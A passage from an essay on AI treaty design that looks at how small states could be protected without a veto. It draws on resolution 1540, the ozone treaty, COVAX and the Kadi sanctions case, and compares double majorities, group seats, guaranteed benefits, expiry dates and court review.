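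Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, met more resistance. It requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control related materials. Supporters argued that existing treaties dealt mainly with governments and that a new treaty would take too long. India warned that lawmaking by the Security Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, then a council member, said that fifteen states could not represent the world and that the five permanent members, which hold vetoes, would not enforce their own duty to disarm.

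About 50 states spoke in an open debate before the vote. Most of them had no vote, but the debate brought out objections and changed the text. The sponsors dropped a reference to intercepting shipments, which China opposed, and added a clause preserving states' rights and duties under existing weapons treaties. Pakistan then voted in favour but declared that it would not admit inspectors to its nuclear sites.

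More than 180 states have since reported to the committee that oversees resolution 1540. This is consistent with Helfer's argument, because most governments had their own reasons to keep such weapons from terrorists. But a report takes little effort to write, and many poorer states have struggled to pass and enforce the required laws. The committee's original term was two years, and the council has extended it until 2032.

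The council could adopt a similar resolution on AI, such as one requiring every state to stop private groups from using AI to make pathogens. The United States and China, the leading AI powers, have vetoes, so the council could bind small states to rules those two accept, but small states could not use it to impose a training cap on either.

### Safeguards that could replace a veto

Treaty drafters can give weak states some protection without letting each of them stop a measure.

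| Safeguard | What it guards against | Can one small state block a measure? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double majority | Rules that most states in either group oppose | No | Does not help a state that disagrees with its own group |
| Group seats | Decisions made without weaker states in the room | No, unless the board needs consensus | A representative may not share every member's view |
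| Guaranteed benefits | Limits that bring poorer members nothing in return | No, but it may be able to suspend some of its own duties | Richer members may deliver late |
| Exemptions for states with no frontier developers | Heavy costs for states that pose little danger | No | Developers may move to exempt states |
| Expiry date | A temporary limit becoming permanent | Only if renewal needs consensus | Developers may wait for the limit to lapse |
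| Court review | Decisions that exceed the body's powers or single out a state unfairly | No, though a court could suspend or annul one | Slow, and it does not decide whether a limit is wise |

The ozone treaty requires a double majority if its parties vote on tighter limits. Suppose the COP31 climate talks had needed a similar one, with one majority among industrialised countries and another among the rest. The EU's 27 members, Britain and Norway make up well over half of the 40 or so countries on the climate convention's industrialised list, so they could have stopped the pact. Panama and the Marshall Islands could not have stopped it if most developing countries were willing to adopt it. A double majority in an AI treaty would likewise protect Barbados only from terms that most states without frontier developers opposed.

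Group seats help less, although they would make it harder for a majority to overlook problems. The board of the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries, has 12 seats for developed countries and 12 for developing ones, including one for small island states. But small island states in Antalya were on both sides of the argument over fossil fuels, according to Chatterjee and Kung. A single representative would have had to choose a side or say nothing.

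Guaranteed benefits more directly address the fear of losing access to AI. A treaty could reserve computing time and safe access to leading models for members without AI developers. Rich countries' promises alone are a poor guarantee. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered about half that. The ozone treaty gave developing countries somewhat more protection by stating that their capacity to comply would depend on receiving aid. An AI treaty could let poorer members suspend their fees and some reporting duties if they did not receive the promised access, while keeping the training cap in force.

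A country with no large data centres could also be exempt from most paperwork until it hosted a cluster above a set size. The exemption would have to depend on where the chips were, because otherwise a foreign company could move its training to an exempt country. The exemption would save poor countries money but would not stop the leading countries from denying them chips.

An expiry date would address the fear that a limit will lock in today's leaders better than a veto would. If an AI cap needed a double majority for renewal every five years, states without developers would keep, as a group, the kind of leverage that non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely. But a disagreement over benefits could end a limit the world still needed. The treaty could reduce that risk by extending the cap for a year while members negotiated.

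A court can help a state or company that no majority will defend. In 2001 the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a sanctions list without giving him a way to contest the decision. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure that froze his assets. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and in 2012 it removed Kadi from the list.

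Court review changed how a powerful body worked, but the first judgment from the EU's highest court took seven years. A country wrongly cut off from chips would need a decision within weeks. Members would also have to accept a court's authority when they joined, because international courts generally cannot hear a case against a state that has not consented.

The double majority comes closest to replacing the veto, because it can stop a measure before adoption without giving that power to any one small state. Court review would cover some of the cases it misses, in which most weak states are willing to let one of them suffer. For an AI limit, an expiry date and guaranteed access matter almost as much, since small states would mainly object to being excluded permanently. The founders could remove all of these protections if they alone could amend the treaty, as they can under MIRI's draft.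 Small states would therefore need to insist, before signing, that the double majority apply to amendments too.
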